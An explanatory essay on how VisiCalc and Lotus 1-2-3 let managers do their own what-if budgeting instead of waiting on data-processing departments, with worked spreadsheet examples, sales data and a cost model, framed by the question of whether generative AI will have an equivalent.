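# The spreadsheet and the spread of computing, and whether generative AI will have an equivalent

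## How people got answers from computers before 1979

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding a number, a label or a formula that refers to other cells. When someone changes a number, the program recalculates every result that depends on it. VisiCalc, which went on sale for the Apple II in 1979, brought the idea to personal computers. It became the standard example of a killer application, a program so useful that people buy the machine, or change how they work, to use it. (The earliest known use of the phrase in print is from 1988.) The main attraction was what-if calculation, which means changing one assumption in a model to see how the results change. People who could not program could now do this themselves.

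In end-user computing, the people who need a result do the computing themselves, without going through a specialist department. Benson described it in *A Field Study of End User Computing* (1983) as interactive computing by people who were not data-processing professionals.

People who cannot program can also send requests to large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM learns to predict text, and it can answer questions and write prose and code. People disagree about whether LLMs have an equivalent of the spreadsheet, or will get one. Judging the comparison requires knowing what people did before spreadsheets.

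### One budget request

This example follows a fictional manager at a manufacturing firm in about 1975 through the real steps of preparing the next year's budget.

The budget has twelve monthly columns and six rows: sales, materials, wages, rent, total costs and profit. Sales start from a known figure in January and grow by 1% a month. Materials cost 40% of sales, and wages and rent stay constant. The manager now wants to know what happens if sales grow by 2% a month instead. January stays the same, but sales, materials, total costs and profit change in each of the other eleven months, which makes 44 new figures. The annual totals of those four rows also change, bringing the count to 48. The arithmetic is easy, but there is a lot of it, and a real budget has many more rows.

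If the firm had a computer, a central data-processing department controlled it and wrote and ran the firm's programs. EDP Analyzer (1976), a newsletter for computing managers, listed the department's functions as system development, programming, data entry and computer operations, and a request passed through them in roughly that order. An analyst met with the manager to specify what the budget had to show. The job then waited behind other departments' jobs. When its turn came, a programmer wrote the program, typically in COBOL, the usual language for business software. Clerks keyed in the figures, and operators ran the program in a batch, meaning the machine worked through a queue of jobs with no user at a terminal. The manager received a printout some time later.

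Changing the growth rate from 1% to 2% was easier if the programmer had anticipated the change. If the program read the rate as an input, a clerk could key in the new figure and the job went back into the batch queue. If the rate was written into the program, or if the manager wanted a separate row for overtime, somebody had to change the code, and the request went back to the start. Winograd (1996), in *The Spreadsheet*, describes a nearly unbridgeable separation between program and data in the financial software of the time, and a corresponding one between programmer and accountant.

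Bell Canada and AT&T budgeted on forms with 2,000 cells, and their computing groups had to rewrite Fortran programs to change a form. The wait was six months to two years, according to History of Information's *Rene Pardo & Remy Landau Introduce LANPAR, the First Commercial Electronic Spreadsheet*. With a two-year wait, a new form for an annual budget would have arrived after that year was over.

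### How long people waited

The evidence on backlogs is patchier than their reputation would suggest. It consists of individual cases, interviews and audits more than averages across firms.

For *The Management of End User Computing* (1981), Rockart and Flannery interviewed about thirty computer users at a multi-billion-dollar company that made information-processing products, which they call APEX. One programmer there said that a user who went to the traditional systems group would wait at least eight months for development to begin. The programmer added that design and programming might then take years, by which time the user's needs would probably have changed. This programmer worked for an in-house competitor of that group, so this account may be exaggerated. But every user they interviewed complained that the traditional department was unresponsive, and Rockart and Flannery thought this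 was quite possibly the main reason people had gone elsewhere.

Minnesota's central computing bureau had 381 authorised staff and was comparable in size to the computing centre of 3M, the manufacturer. *Evaluation of the Information Services Bureau* (1980), by the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, examined twenty of the bureau's development projects. Eleven were successfully in use, six were still in development, and the state had cancelled three as failures. Almost all had run late, and two-thirds had gone well over budget. The bureau had expected the four largest to cost about $1.3 million together, but they had so far cost about $4.4 million. It had no effective way to prioritise requests, consistently underestimated how long its own work would take, and kept losing experienced programmers because other employers offered better pay and prospects.

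The auditors also found that in a significant number of projects, the bureau and its clients could not settle on a design and move on to the next phase. This seems like the most important finding for what came later. A department that builds to a specification needs customers who know in advance what they want, but someone exploring a budget doesn't know, because they think of the second question only after seeing the first results.

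The same bureau did better with routine work. It ran about 1,200 regular jobs, and 82% of the users the auditors sampled were very satisfied or usually satisfied with its overall performance, even though the auditors found serious accuracy problems in 23% of the jobs they reviewed and serious timeliness problems in 23%. The auditors guessed that users had low expectations, possibly because they were comparing the computer with doing the work by hand. The bureau may not be typical of private firms, since it belonged to a state and was in enough trouble for legislators to order a study of it. Still, it is plausible that central computing suited a report that looked the same every month much better than a question somebody had just thought of.

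A larger survey, Alloway and Quillard's *User Managers' Systems Needs* (1983), drew on responses from more than five hundred managers and found an "overwhelming" level of demand for new systems, though it doesn't show how long they waited. Backlogs continued after personal computers arrived. In Cutter Consortium's *Application Development Backlogs* (1999), over 30% of the companies surveyed reported a backlog of 13 to 24 months. So the spreadsheet at most removed certain kinds of question from the queue.

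### Ways around the department

The obvious alternative to a computer was a paper "spread sheet", which to an accountant meant a large sheet with columns and rows that laid out a business's costs, income and taxes in one place, as Power explains in *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*. The totals from several sheets often went into a larger master sheet. Correcting one figure therefore meant redoing every total that depended on it, up to the master sheet, which could take hours with pencil, rubber and calculator, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*.

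*A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984) describes how Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with forty to fifty clients, most of them small businesses, worked before he had a spreadsheet program. He wrote in light pencil so that he could erase. If a client asked what would happen if the interest rate were 18% instead of 15%, Jackson had to redo the whole sheet on a hand calculator, and an employee then checked each figure. He estimated that this took twenty hours, compared with fifteen minutes using a spreadsheet program. In *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015), Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston, recalled that a single change could take a day. These figures are best treated as rough, since nobody timed the work and both men were enthusiastic converts to spreadsheets.

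Working on paper required no programming or permission, and anybody could follow the calculations. But it was laborious, which tended to limit how many questions people asked. Few people would ask for a fifth scenario when each one took a day. Programmable calculators helped with the arithmetic, but as Winograd notes, the user still had to punch in numbers and write down the results.

Time-sharing let many people use one large computer directly, through terminals. Sometimes the computer belonged to their own company, and sometimes to an outside firm that sold the service. In about half of the cases in EDP Analyzer (1979), companies used outside time-sharing services to provide information for managers. Even so, computers supplied only a small part of what managers needed to know.

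At Rockart and Flannery's APEX, the in-house time-sharing system had more than 3,000 users and took up a quarter of the operating budget for data processing. Most programs were written in APL, which made them quick to write but expensive to run and hard to document. Users willingly paid the premium for speed and control over their own schedule.

However, Rockart and Flannery estimated from APEX and the other companies in their study that 70% to 80% of so-called end users wrote no code and typically worked through menus that somebody else had built. About 10% wrote programs for their own needs. The rest wrote programs for other people, in some cases full time, under job titles such as "financial analyst". A manager at APEX recalled that people had written their own programs when APL first arrived, but gradually stopped as small groups of experts formed in each department. It was an improvement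 that they no longer had to wait in the central queue, but they still had to ask someone in their department to write the program.

There were also electronic spreadsheets of a kind. Richard Mattessich, an accounting professor at Berkeley, published a budgeting program in 1964, although two research assistants wrote the code, according to *Early History of Spreadsheets*. In 1969 the Canadians Rene Pardo and Remy Landau developed LANPAR because telephone companies were having trouble with their budget forms. A formula in LANPAR could refer to a cell further along in the grid, and the program worked out the correct order of calculation. According to Rene Pardo's *Entrepreneur Innovator Educator Influencer*, AT&T's budgeting department, telephone companies across North America and General Motors used it in the early 1970s. So the central idea was at least ten years old when VisiCalc appeared,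 but LANPAR ran on mainframes and time-sharing services, and its customers were some of the largest corporations in the world.

Financial planning languages came closest to giving managers what they wanted. In 1975 Gerald Wagner, who taught engineering at the University of Texas, was running a seminar for executives. During a break he wrote some assumptions on a whiteboard as equations in ordinary English, and a few weeks later a student brought him a working prototype. It became IFPS, the Interactive Financial Planning System, which Wagner's company sold. A manager's budget might contain a line like "materials = 40% of sales", and the computer would calculate the amount. Interviewed in *Jerry Wagner comments on DSS past, present and future* (Power, 2003), Wagner said he saw no purpose in distinguishing a planning language from a spreadsheet, except that his was wordier and less cryptic.

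These products were already a good business. INPUT's *Financial Management and Planning Services and Software Markets* (1979), a market study, put spending on them at $185 million in 1978, 76% of it on remote computing services. Of the users INPUT interviewed, 60% had begun using such services within the previous three years. INPUT expected the market to triple in about five years. Its reasons included inflation, fear of recession, and government wage and price controls, all of which make managers want projections for several scenarios.

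But buying one was a corporate decision. The finance director, controller or treasurer had to approve it, and in smaller companies often the president. Nearly all the vendors considered consultants very important or essential to a sale. Most of the customers who told INPUT they intended to change their equipment were looking to minicomputers, which were smaller than mainframes but still far from something an accountant might buy in a shop. INPUT held these interviews between November 1978 and January 1979, when work on VisiCalc had already begun.

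Companies were already spending heavily on what-if calculation before the spreadsheet, so the spreadsheet did not create the demand for it. Individuals without a corporate budget had much poorer options. As a business student in 1978, Dan Bricklin, VisiCalc's co-inventor, could do his assignment by hand or use what Power calls a clumsy time-sharing program.

### Who is the first customer?

With a spreadsheet, the manager from 1975 could type 2% in place of 1% and the 48 numbers would change. The manager, who asked the question, would also be the first to see the new profit line, and would have a decision to make and some reason to care whether the figure was right. The person at the keyboard is usually the first to use the result, though spreadsheets also go to clients, bosses and banks, and Jackson built his for paying customers.

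The same can be true of someone using an LLM, for instance when a person asks which of two loans is cheaper and then takes one. But people also ask LLMs for job applications, school essays and status reports. These are meant for someone else to read, and the user may barely look at them.

It helps to separate three kinds of output:

- An answer that the asker reads, such as the cost of a loan or the meaning of a clause in a lease.
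- A text for someone else to read, grade, approve or act on.
- A tool that the asker can run again with new inputs, such as a program or a working budget model.

A spreadsheet gives a manager both an answer and a tool. It shows the profit and keeps the formulas behind it, so the manager can change the growth rate again next month. Self-service analysis in the full sense means getting an answer from one's own data and assumptions, without a specialist, in a form one can check and change. If a chatbot only states the profit in a paragraph, the manager has nothing to rerun, but an LLM can provide that by writing a program or filling in a spreadsheet.

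The kinds also differ in who has to spend the time and skill needed to find out whether a result is right. Someone who asks for an answer has to check it, and will often suffer from a mistake as well. Someone who writes a text for another person can leave the checking to the reader. A tool needs checking once before anyone relies on it, and again whenever somebody changes it, because an error in a formula will affect every later run.

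The same words can fall into different categories depending on how they are used. A summary of a contract is an answer if the person who requested it wants to know what they are about to sign. If they forward it to a client unread, it is a text for someone else. Usage logs that record only what people typed, and not what they did with the result, will often fail to show the difference.

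## How VisiCalc and Lotus 1-2-3 let managers calculate for themselves, 1978 to 1985

Dan Bricklin had studied computer science at MIT and led a word-processing project at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a maker of minicomputers, before he went to Harvard Business School. When a group project at Harvard needed some figures, he ran to the computer lab and wrote a small program in BASIC, a simple programming language. It took forever, he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004). His friend Alan Backus, who had a programmable HP calculator, got an answer right away.

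Bricklin did not have to wait for a data-processing department or persuade a programmer, but using a computer was still the worse option because writing a program was a slow way to answer a question someone had just thought of.

### Why a grid

At first Bricklin wanted something much less rigid than a spreadsheet. He imagined a calculator with a ball on its underside for pointing and a display floating in front of him, so that he could put numbers wherever he liked and still look people in the face. But formulas refer to other numbers, so those numbers need names. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston* (2004), he says he considered having the program number the values in the order the user created them, or having users name the values themselves, which he thought they wouldn't bother to do. In the spring of 1978 he settled on a grid, like the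 one on a map, which gave every position a name before anybody put anything there.

Bob Frankston, a friend from MIT who wrote the program that eventually went on sale, considers this the big break. He told the Computer History Museum workshop that people expect more features to make a design easier, but "a reduction in features" made this one feasible. Users could no longer put a number anywhere they liked on the screen, but every number had a name and there was an obvious place to start typing.

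Bricklin's other idea came from word processing, where people type straight into the page they are going to print. He wanted the same for numbers. A BASIC or Fortran program had separate statements for reading the inputs, calculating and laying out the results, and Bricklin told the Charles Babbage Institute that the layout was always the hardest part. In his first attempt, the user switched the whole screen between values, formulas and formatting, but this did not work for people. He found a better arrangement on the Harris 2200, a machine for composing display advertisements. When an operator selected a piece of type, a list at the side showed its font, size and position. Similarly, VisiCalc's grid showed the results, and a separate line showed the formula in the selected cell.

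### A three-year forecast

Suppose a manager expects sales of 100,000 in the first year, growing by 10% a year. Variable costs, such as materials, are 60% of sales, and fixed costs are 25,000 a year. The manager could enter this in a spreadsheet as follows, with the three years in columns B, C and D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth | 0.10 | | |
| 2 | Cost share | 0.60 | | |
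| 3 | Sales | 100000 | B3*(1+B1) | C3*(1+B1) |
| 4 | Variable costs | B3*B2 | C3*B2 | D3*B2 |
| 5 | Fixed costs | 25000 | 25000 | 25000 |
| 6 | Profit | B3-B4-B5 | C3-C4-C5 | D3-D4-D5 |

B3 is the cell in column B and row 3, and the asterisk means multiplication. The screen shows the results of the formulas, so row 6 reads 15,000, 19,000 and 23,400. If the manager now types 0.12 into B1, six cells change:

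| Cell | What it holds | At 10% growth | At 12% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Sales, year 2 | 110,000 | 112,000 |
| D3 | Sales, year 3 | 121,000 | 125,440 |
| C4 | Variable costs, year 2 | 66,000 | 67,200 |
| D4 | Variable costs, year 3 | 72,600 | 75,264 |
| C6 | Profit, year 2 | 19,000 | 19,800 |
| D6 | Profit, year 3 | 23,400 | 25,176 |

The sheet has two more formulas, B4 and B6, but growth doesn't affect the first year, so their results stay the same. VisiCalc recalculated them anyway, because it went through every formula on the sheet after each change.

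The manager can type the formula in C3 and copy it to D3, rather than typing all eight formulas. In the copy, B3 has to become C3, because each year's sales grow from those of the year before, but B1 has to remain B1, because there is only one growth rate. A reference that changes when copied is called relative, and one that stays the same is called absolute. VisiCalc users had to choose between the two for each reference every time they copied a formula. Multiplan, Microsoft's first spreadsheet, and later Lotus 1-2-3 stored the choice in the formula. A user of 1-2-3 could write $B$1 once, and the reference would stay fixed in every copy. Copying makes large models practical, since extending this forecast from three years to ten takes a few copy commands.

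The order of calculation matters too. VisiCalc worked down each column in turn, starting with A, or across the rows if the user preferred. Both orders work for the sheet above, where every formula refers only to cells above it or to its left. But suppose the manager wants the total profit for the three years at the top, and puts B6+C6+D6 into D1. After the change to 12%, the total should be 59,976. If VisiCalc calculates by column, it updates D1 after B6 and C6 but before D6, so D1 shows 58,200. If it calculates by row, it reaches D1 before updating any of the profits, so D1 shows the old total of 57,400. A second recalculation gives the right answer either way, but the user has to know it is needed.

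Lotus 1-2-3 avoided this, as LANPAR had, by working out which cells each formula depended on and calculating those first.

### The same change on paper and in BASIC

On paper, the manager would rub out six figures and work out six new ones. That takes a few minutes for a model this small, plus some time for checking. In BASIC, the whole forecast fits into six lines:

```
10 G = 0.10
20 S = 100000
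30 FOR Y = 1 TO 3
40 PRINT Y, S, S*0.6, S - S*0.6 - 25000
50 S = S*(1+G)
60 NEXT Y
```

Someone with this program can retype line 10 with 0.12, type RUN and see the new profits within seconds. So for a change the programmer foresaw, BASIC is about as quick as a spreadsheet.

The BASIC program does much worse with exceptions, which are common in real budgets. Suppose the firm will need a bigger building, and fixed costs will rise to 30,000 in the third year only. The spreadsheet user types 30000 into D5, and the third-year profit drops from 25,176 to 20,176. The BASIC program uses the same fixed costs in every year, so somebody who understands the loop in lines 30 to 60 has to add a condition for year 3.

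In *VisiCorp 1978-1984*, a case study of VisiCalc's publisher, business-school professor Richard Rumelt (2003) writes that VisiCalc did not require users to define the full structure of a model in advance and encouraged them to build it up bit by bit. Minnesota's central bureau could not offer this to clients who were unable to settle on a design.

### Making it plain enough and small enough

One of Bricklin's professors, Barbara Jackson, taught financial forecasting tools and kept pushing him to make the program simpler. She told him that senior executives did not use forecasting tools, so his competition was calculations on the back of an envelope. Bricklin wrote a reference card while Frankston was still writing the code, and they changed any feature that was hard to describe. When Bricklin gave classmates the card and the manual, they started using the program without reading either.

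VisiCalc's designers made some choices so that the results would look familiar. Most computers calculate in binary, which can turn a round number into something ending in .999. VisiCalc used decimal arithmetic, like a calculator, and Frankston said that they wanted it to make the same mistakes as an accountant working by hand. They also had it work through formulas strictly from left to right, because they thought people calculated that way, so 2+3*4 gave 20 instead of the standard 14. Frankston later conceded to the Charles Babbage Institute that people who used calculators were accustomed to doing the multiplication first.

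The Apple II had very little memory. Frankston and Bricklin aimed for a program that would run in 16 kilobytes and ended up needing 32. They dropped a help system because it would have taken about 2,000 bytes. They wanted to drop sines and cosines too, but had to keep them because an early mention in the magazine *Byte* had used those functions as its only example.

Computer people who saw VisiCalc said they could write something like that in BASIC, and people who knew nothing about computers assumed that computers could already do everything. But when Bricklin showed it to Joel Skolnick, who handled the finances of a computer shop, Skolnick started shaking. He said that this was what he did all day, and that work that took him a week would now take 15 minutes. Nobody measured the time saved, and Bricklin was recalling the remark 25 years later, but it fits what the accountants Don Jackson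 and Allen Sneider recalled.

Frankston explained the idea at a conference in 1979 with a story about telephones. A study in the 1930s had concluded that the telephone system would need everybody to be an operator by the 1950s. By then everybody was one, because the dial had made it easy to connect a call. He said VisiCalc would make everybody a programmer in the same way. Few outsiders heard him, because nearly everyone in the audience worked for his company or its publisher.

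### Prices and sales

VisiCalc's publisher was Personal Software, a small firm that sold chess and bridge programs and later renamed itself VisiCorp. Its founder, Dan Fylstra, asked dealers and others what VisiCalc should cost, and they named prices between about $35 and $400, mostly under $100. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dan Fylstra* (2004), he said he chose the highest price he thought viable, $99, and soon raised it to $150, then $200 and briefly $250. He thinks it was undoubtedly underpriced. The financial modelling languages that did the same job cost $20,000 or more, according to Rumelt.

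Ed Esber, the marketing manager, once told Bricklin that the more he raised VisiCalc's price, the more copies he sold. The market was growing anyway, so the higher prices may not have caused the extra sales. But they may have done little harm, because the program was a small part of the total cost. Bricklin estimated that a customer might pay $5,000 for a computer with a good printer to run it.

VisiCalc's sales "took off from the very beginning", according to Fylstra (2004) in *The Creation and Destruction of VisiCalc*, who refers readers to figures published by his business partner Peter Jennings. Those figures are more mixed. Jennings writes in *VisiCalc 1979* that the first copy went out on October 17, 1979, and that the company had shipped 1,293 by the end of that month. His table then appears to show 1,077 copies in November, 1,888 in December, 1,903 in January, 785 in February and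 687 in March, which brings the total to 7,633. By these figures, the company shipped fewer copies in all of March than in the last two weeks of October.

Some of the early shipments probably went to dealers stocking their shelves, which would make the later drop look worse than it was. But the total fits Bricklin's recollection that early sales were pretty meager, at about 1,000 a month, until Radio Shack and Hewlett-Packard began to advertise versions for their own computers. He also remembered almost no coverage in the general press until late 1980 or 1981.

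The later totals are much larger:

| Date | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 1979 | 1,293 copies | Jennings |
| End of March 1980 | 7,633 copies | Jennings, added up |
| Spring 1981 | 100,000 copies | Rumelt |
| Early 1984 | about 700,000 users | Rumelt |

The reference publisher EBSCO gives an intermediate figure of more than 200,000 copies by 1982. If the first three totals in the table are right, sales rose from under 1,000 a month in early 1980 to an average of more than 7,000 a month over the following year. So the growth came roughly a year after the launch, partly because of versions for other computers.

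Revenue figures allow a rough check on whether VisiCalc could have sold 100,000 copies by the spring of 1981. Personal Software took in $3.7 million in 1980. Dealers got a discount of about 35%, so they would have paid roughly $65 for a $99.50 program, which implies sales of about 57,000 copies. Reaching 100,000 by the spring is possible, but it would have taken very strong sales at the start of 1981 or a lot of cheap copies sold through computer manufacturers. Strong sales are quite believable, since VisiCalc's revenue was about $14 million in 1981 and $22.6 million in 1982.

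Rumelt gives the company's revenue for 1979 as $882,000, almost all of it from VisiCalc. But even at full price, the 4,258 copies in Jennings's table up to December would have brought in only $424,000. Either one of the figures is wrong or the financial year ended later than December.

Still, the launch was a success for a firm that Fylstra had started with $500. The first month's sales more than covered the marketing costs and the advances the firm had paid for VisiCalc's development.

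### How many Apple IIs did it sell?

The claim that VisiCalc made the Apple II successful rests mostly on what people in the business noticed. Customers came into shops to buy VisiCalc "and something to run it on", according to a 1984 magazine article quoted by the Wall Street Journal (2019). Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, credited the company's success to VisiCalc and the floppy disk drive. He said the perception after VisiCalc was that 90% of Apple IIs were going to small businesses. Jennings recalled seeing a few Apples on managers' desks at the headquarters of Tandy, which owned Radio Shack and made a competing computer. Tandy had bought them specifically to run VisiCalc.

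These anecdotes are good evidence that some people bought an Apple II because of VisiCalc, but they don't show how many. The summary of Fylstra's oral history says VisiCalc sold "tens of thousands" of the machines but gives no count, and Wozniak's 90% is also an impression.

VisiCalc's sales figures limit how many Apple IIs people could have bought to run it. Each legitimate copy can account for at most about one computer, so the program could have led to no more than about 7,600 Apple II sales by the end of March 1980 and 100,000 by the spring of 1981. Pirated copies raise these limits somewhat, but the true number for 1981 must have been well below 100,000, because some copies ran on other makes and some buyers already owned an Apple. Tens of thousands by 1981 therefore seems plausible, but this is an estimate, and nobody appears to have surveyed customers at the time about why they were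 buying.

Bricklin pointed out at the Computer History Museum workshop that the Apple II had no lowercase letters, which made it hopeless for word processing. He thought VisiCalc was the only thing a business could usefully run on it. If he was right, most purchases by businesses in the first year or two probably depended on VisiCalc.

The Apple II also helped VisiCalc. Bricklin had wanted to write the program for a small DEC machine, but DEC's salesman couldn't get him any information about it. Fylstra steered him to the Apple II, partly because independent shops sold it and new ones were opening all the time. According to Wozniak, it was also the only early home computer with enough memory. Apple introduced Fylstra to its distributors, who let him demonstrate VisiCalc to hundreds of shop managers. Fylstra says that the program, the computer and the shops each needed the other two. Sales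 data alone are probably not enough to divide the credit among them.

### Why Lotus 1-2-3 won on the IBM PC

IBM announced its personal computer in August 1981, and VisiCalc was available for it within about a week. This version earned more than any other, but Software Arts, the company Bricklin and Frankston had set up to write VisiCalc, produced it largely by converting the code for older machines. Fylstra recalls that it had essentially the same features as the original and could use only 64 kilobytes of the machine's memory. Bricklin disputes the memory figure and says the limit was 512 kilobytes, as stated on the box.

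Mitch Kapor had been VisiCorp's product manager for VisiCalc. He left in 1980, sold VisiCorp the rights to two programs he had written, and used the $1.2 million from the sale to found Lotus. Lotus began shipping 1-2-3 in January 1983, and by March it was the best-selling business program. VisiCalc's revenue peaked that January and declined from then on.

1-2-3 cost $495, about twice as much as VisiCalc, so price doesn't explain this. It combined a fast spreadsheet with charts and a simple database. Jonathan Sachs, who wrote it, started in C, which makes programs easier to move between computers. He and Kapor gave up that portability and rewrote 1-2-3 for the IBM PC alone, in assembly language, which uses the processor's own instructions.

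The competing products help to show why 1-2-3 succeeded. VisiCalc was also very fast, but it lacked 1-2-3's features. Context MBA had similar features, but its makers had written it in a form of Pascal, and Bricklin remembered it as ten or twenty times slower. Multiplan had more features than VisiCalc, but Microsoft had designed it to run on many machines, and its programming language limited it to 64 kilobytes. The companies behind these three products had all spread their effort over many computers when nobody knew which one would win, while Kapor had correctly bet on one.

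Bricklin thought the 1-2-3 features people cared about first were rather dull. They could make some columns wider than others, put commas in large numbers and type long labels, so they could put a printout directly into a report. Bricklin told the Charles Babbage Institute that you really couldn't do that with VisiCalc. He ranked charts next, because people could use those in reports too. Frankston added that for many users the value was simply in selling ideas or protecting themselves from blame. So even in the first few years, the people doing the calculations were often preparing something for others to read, and a product that helped them do this better could take over the market.

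VisiCalc's owners had known about most of these gaps. On the day the program first shipped, Jennings filled a sheet with features it lacked, many of which later appeared in 1-2-3. Fylstra and Bricklin disagree about why the fixes took so long. Fylstra says that VisiCorp kept passing on customers' requests and Software Arts didn't act on them. Bricklin says that VisiCorp kept asking for versions for more computers, some of which hardly sold, and wanted the improved VisiCalc for the Apple III first. Both accounts could be true. VisiCorp was also paying 35.7% of its VisiCalc revenue to Software Arts and had put more than $10 million into VisiOn, a system with windows and a mouse that arrived late and ran slowly. In September 1983 VisiCorp sued Software Arts.

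In early 1984 Software Arts announced that it was ending the contract and began selling VisiCalc directly to the public for $99, less than the $120 that shops were paying VisiCorp. Fylstra blames much of VisiCalc's collapse on these moves. But VisiCalc's revenue had been falling for a year by then, so Bricklin's view that 1-2-3 had already won seems more convincing. Even Fylstra thinks that a better VisiCalc would probably have held on to second place at most.

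The two companies settled in September 1984. The next year Lotus bought the assets of Software Arts and stopped publishing VisiCalc.

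## Why firms let employees do their own computing, and whom the results were for, 1981 to 1995

By 1985 some companies were ordering personal computers in bulk. *From PC's to Managerial Workstations* (Laudon, 1985) reports that one of the world's largest brokerage firms had more than 20,000 on order at about $5,000 each, or roughly $100 million. Firms of this size already had data-processing staff, so they needed a reason to pay for computing outside that department.

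### The shortage of programmers

Firms usually let employees do their own computing because they didn't have enough programmers. According to EDP Analyzer (1981), IBM Canada began letting employees in other departments write their own programs in 1974, when its specialists were spending 70% of their time maintaining existing ones. Every new program the specialists wrote added to that maintenance.

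IBM's answer was the information centre, an office whose staff helped other employees use the computer but did no programming for them. They sat beside people trying something unfamiliar, sorted out their difficulties and encouraged them to experiment. The research firm Crwth counted 2,100 such centres by 1984, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Computer End-User Support in the Air Force* (Casey and Kveene, 1991).

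James Martin, who had worked at IBM and wrote popular books on computing, made the general case in *Application development without programmers* (1982). He argued that computers were getting cheaper so fast that companies would soon own far more computing power than their programmers could put to use. Training more programmers would not close the gap, so other employees would have to create applications themselves, with tools such as query languages and report generators, in which the user describes the result and the software works out the steps. Martin would have left systems that can be specified in advance, such as payroll, to professionals. He wanted employees to create the applications that provide information for decisions, because users of these, like the Minnesota bureau's clients, often can't settle on a design beforehand.

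Martin claimed both that programmers were scarce and that users discover their requirements as they go. A tool can solve the first problem without solving the second. *The Last One*, an article about the program generator of the same name, says the software produced bug-free code within minutes of the user keying in a design, so ordinary people could do without expensive experts. They could also change the design and generate a new program on the spot. But they still needed a design to begin with, whereas spreadsheet users could start from a few numbers.

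### Seven companies

Rockart and Flannery's interviews at APEX were the first part of a study of seven companies, which they published in 1983. In all, they interviewed 200 end users and about 50 computing staff. End-user computing, measured by spending on hardware and time-sharing, was growing by 50% to 90% a year, compared with 5% to 15% for traditional data processing.

Rockart and Flannery had picked companies that already did a lot of end-user computing, so these are not average growth rates for business as a whole. Even at APEX, use of the time-sharing system had grown by only about 25% a year over the previous five years. Growth may have sped up later, or the two figures may measure different things.

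The four groups of users they had found at APEX became six in the full study:

| Type of user | What they did |
|---|---|
| Non-programming end users | Worked through menus or fixed procedures that others had written |
| Command-level users | Made simple inquiries and reports, and learned just enough to do so |
| End-user programmers | Wrote applications for their own needs, which colleagues sometimes used too |
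| Functional support personnel | Spent much of their time programming for colleagues in their own department |
| End-user computing support staff | Helped users from a central office such as an information centre |
| Data-processing programmers | Programmed in end-user languages for departments that hired them |

Of these six types, only the command-level users and the end-user programmers mainly got their own answers by giving the computer their own instructions. The last three mostly served other people.

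This matters for Martin's argument because some of the growth came from programming moving into user departments, where the company still paid for it. Rockart and Flannery found that staff numbers in APEX's professional computing groups were tightly limited, but user departments could hire programmers from outside or retrain their own people. A department that could not get a programmer could turn a market researcher into one without changing the organisation chart. Rockart and Flannery considered this perhaps the most interesting of their five reasons for the growth of time-sharing.

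Many firms may also have had little control over whether employees did their own computing. APEX expected departmental budgets to limit spending, but departments throughout the company exceeded them. Laudon surveyed offices in 25 organisations that used personal computers heavily, mainly large New York banks and other financial firms. When he asked who made the important decisions about these machines, individual users ranked first, and the data-processing department ranked only slightly above "no one". He also cites a survey by the magazine *Datamation* of data-processing managers at 2,000 organisations, in which only a quarter knew where all their organisation's personal computers were.

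Firms could more easily tolerate employees doing their own computing while microcomputers handled only a small share of the work. Business microcomputing made up perhaps 5% to 10% of an organisation's data processing, according to the Butler Cox Foundation's *Managing the Microcomputer in Business* (1984).

The obvious objection was that managers have other work to do. Laudon, summarising Benson's interviews in St. Louis, mentions a company where 20 managers spent more than half their time programming. Using managers to make up for a shortage of programmers could be expensive.

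### Sticky information

A shortage of programmers would no longer be a reason to let employees do their own computing if programmers became plentiful. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, offers a reason that would still apply. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), he calls information sticky when it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. If the sticky information needed to solve a problem is all in one place, he expects people to solve the problem there, other things being equal.

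Nardi and Miller's *Twinkling lights and nested loops* (1991) gives the example of Laura, an accountant at an equipment manufacturer, who looked for odd jumps from month to month when she prepared the annual budget. One month had low sales and high expenses. Laura knew that everybody in the industry went to an expensive trade show that month, but a programmer might have taken the figures for a mistake.

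Laura could have told a programmer this in one sentence, but a budget depends on many such facts, and she might not think of one until she saw a number that looked wrong. A specification written in advance would probably leave some out. If she does the calculation herself, she needs to remember each fact only when it becomes relevant.

But programming knowledge is sticky too, so the accountant and the programmer could not easily teach each other. Von Hippel expects work on such a problem to move back and forth between the two. If that is expensive, people may divide the problem into parts that each need only one person's knowledge, or spend money to make some of the knowledge easier to transfer.

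A spreadsheet program is an example of the last solution. Bricklin and Frankston worked out once how to store formulas, recalculate them and display the results, so their customers never had to learn how. The accountants' knowledge was still as hard to transfer as before, but they no longer had to transfer it.

Von Hippel's theory mainly predicts where people will solve problems. It becomes advice about where they should solve them only if the costs are distributed as he describes, and sometimes they favour the specialist. The evidence was also at an early stage. In *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information* (1998), he describes "initial empirical work" linking the stickiness of information to where people solved innovation problems.

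### When does the spreadsheet pay?

A simple cost comparison shows which firms and questions the argument suits. The prices for labour and waiting here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a manager wants *n* variants of a budget, each of which needs a change to the program. A specialist charges a fee *F* for each, including the time spent explaining the change, and the wait costs the manager *W*. The total is *n*(*F* + *W*). With a spreadsheet, the manager pays *B* once to learn the program and build the model, and then *r* for each run, for a total of *B* + *nr*. The two totals are equal when

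*n* = *B* / (*F* + *W* − *r*)

Suppose the fee is $150, the wait costs $50, and the manager's time is worth $25 an hour. Learning and building take 40 hours, and each run takes 12 minutes. Then *B* is $1,000, *r* is $5, and the break-even point is 1,000/195, or about 5.1 variants.

| Variants | Specialist | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $1,005 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $1,025 |
| 6 | $1,200 | $1,030 |
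| 20 | $4,000 | $1,100 |

The spreadsheet is cheaper from the sixth variant on. If the information is sticky, so that the problem is hard enough to explain that the fee doubles to $300, the spreadsheet is cheaper from the third.

Other assumptions favor the specialist. If the programmer anticipated the change, a clerk can type in a new figure and run the job for $20, including the cost of the wait. The manager would then need 67 variants to justify building a spreadsheet, and a monthly report would take more than five years to reach that number.

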